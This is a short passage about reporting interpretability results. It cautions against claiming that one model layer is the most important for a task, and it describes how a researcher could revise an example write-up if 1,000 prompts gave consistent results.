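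It does not support the claim that "layer A is the most important layer for the task". If 1,000 prompts from the same template gave the same averages with narrow intervals, the researcher could delete the last sentence of the specimen and update the counts, but would have to keep the sentence about changed answers.
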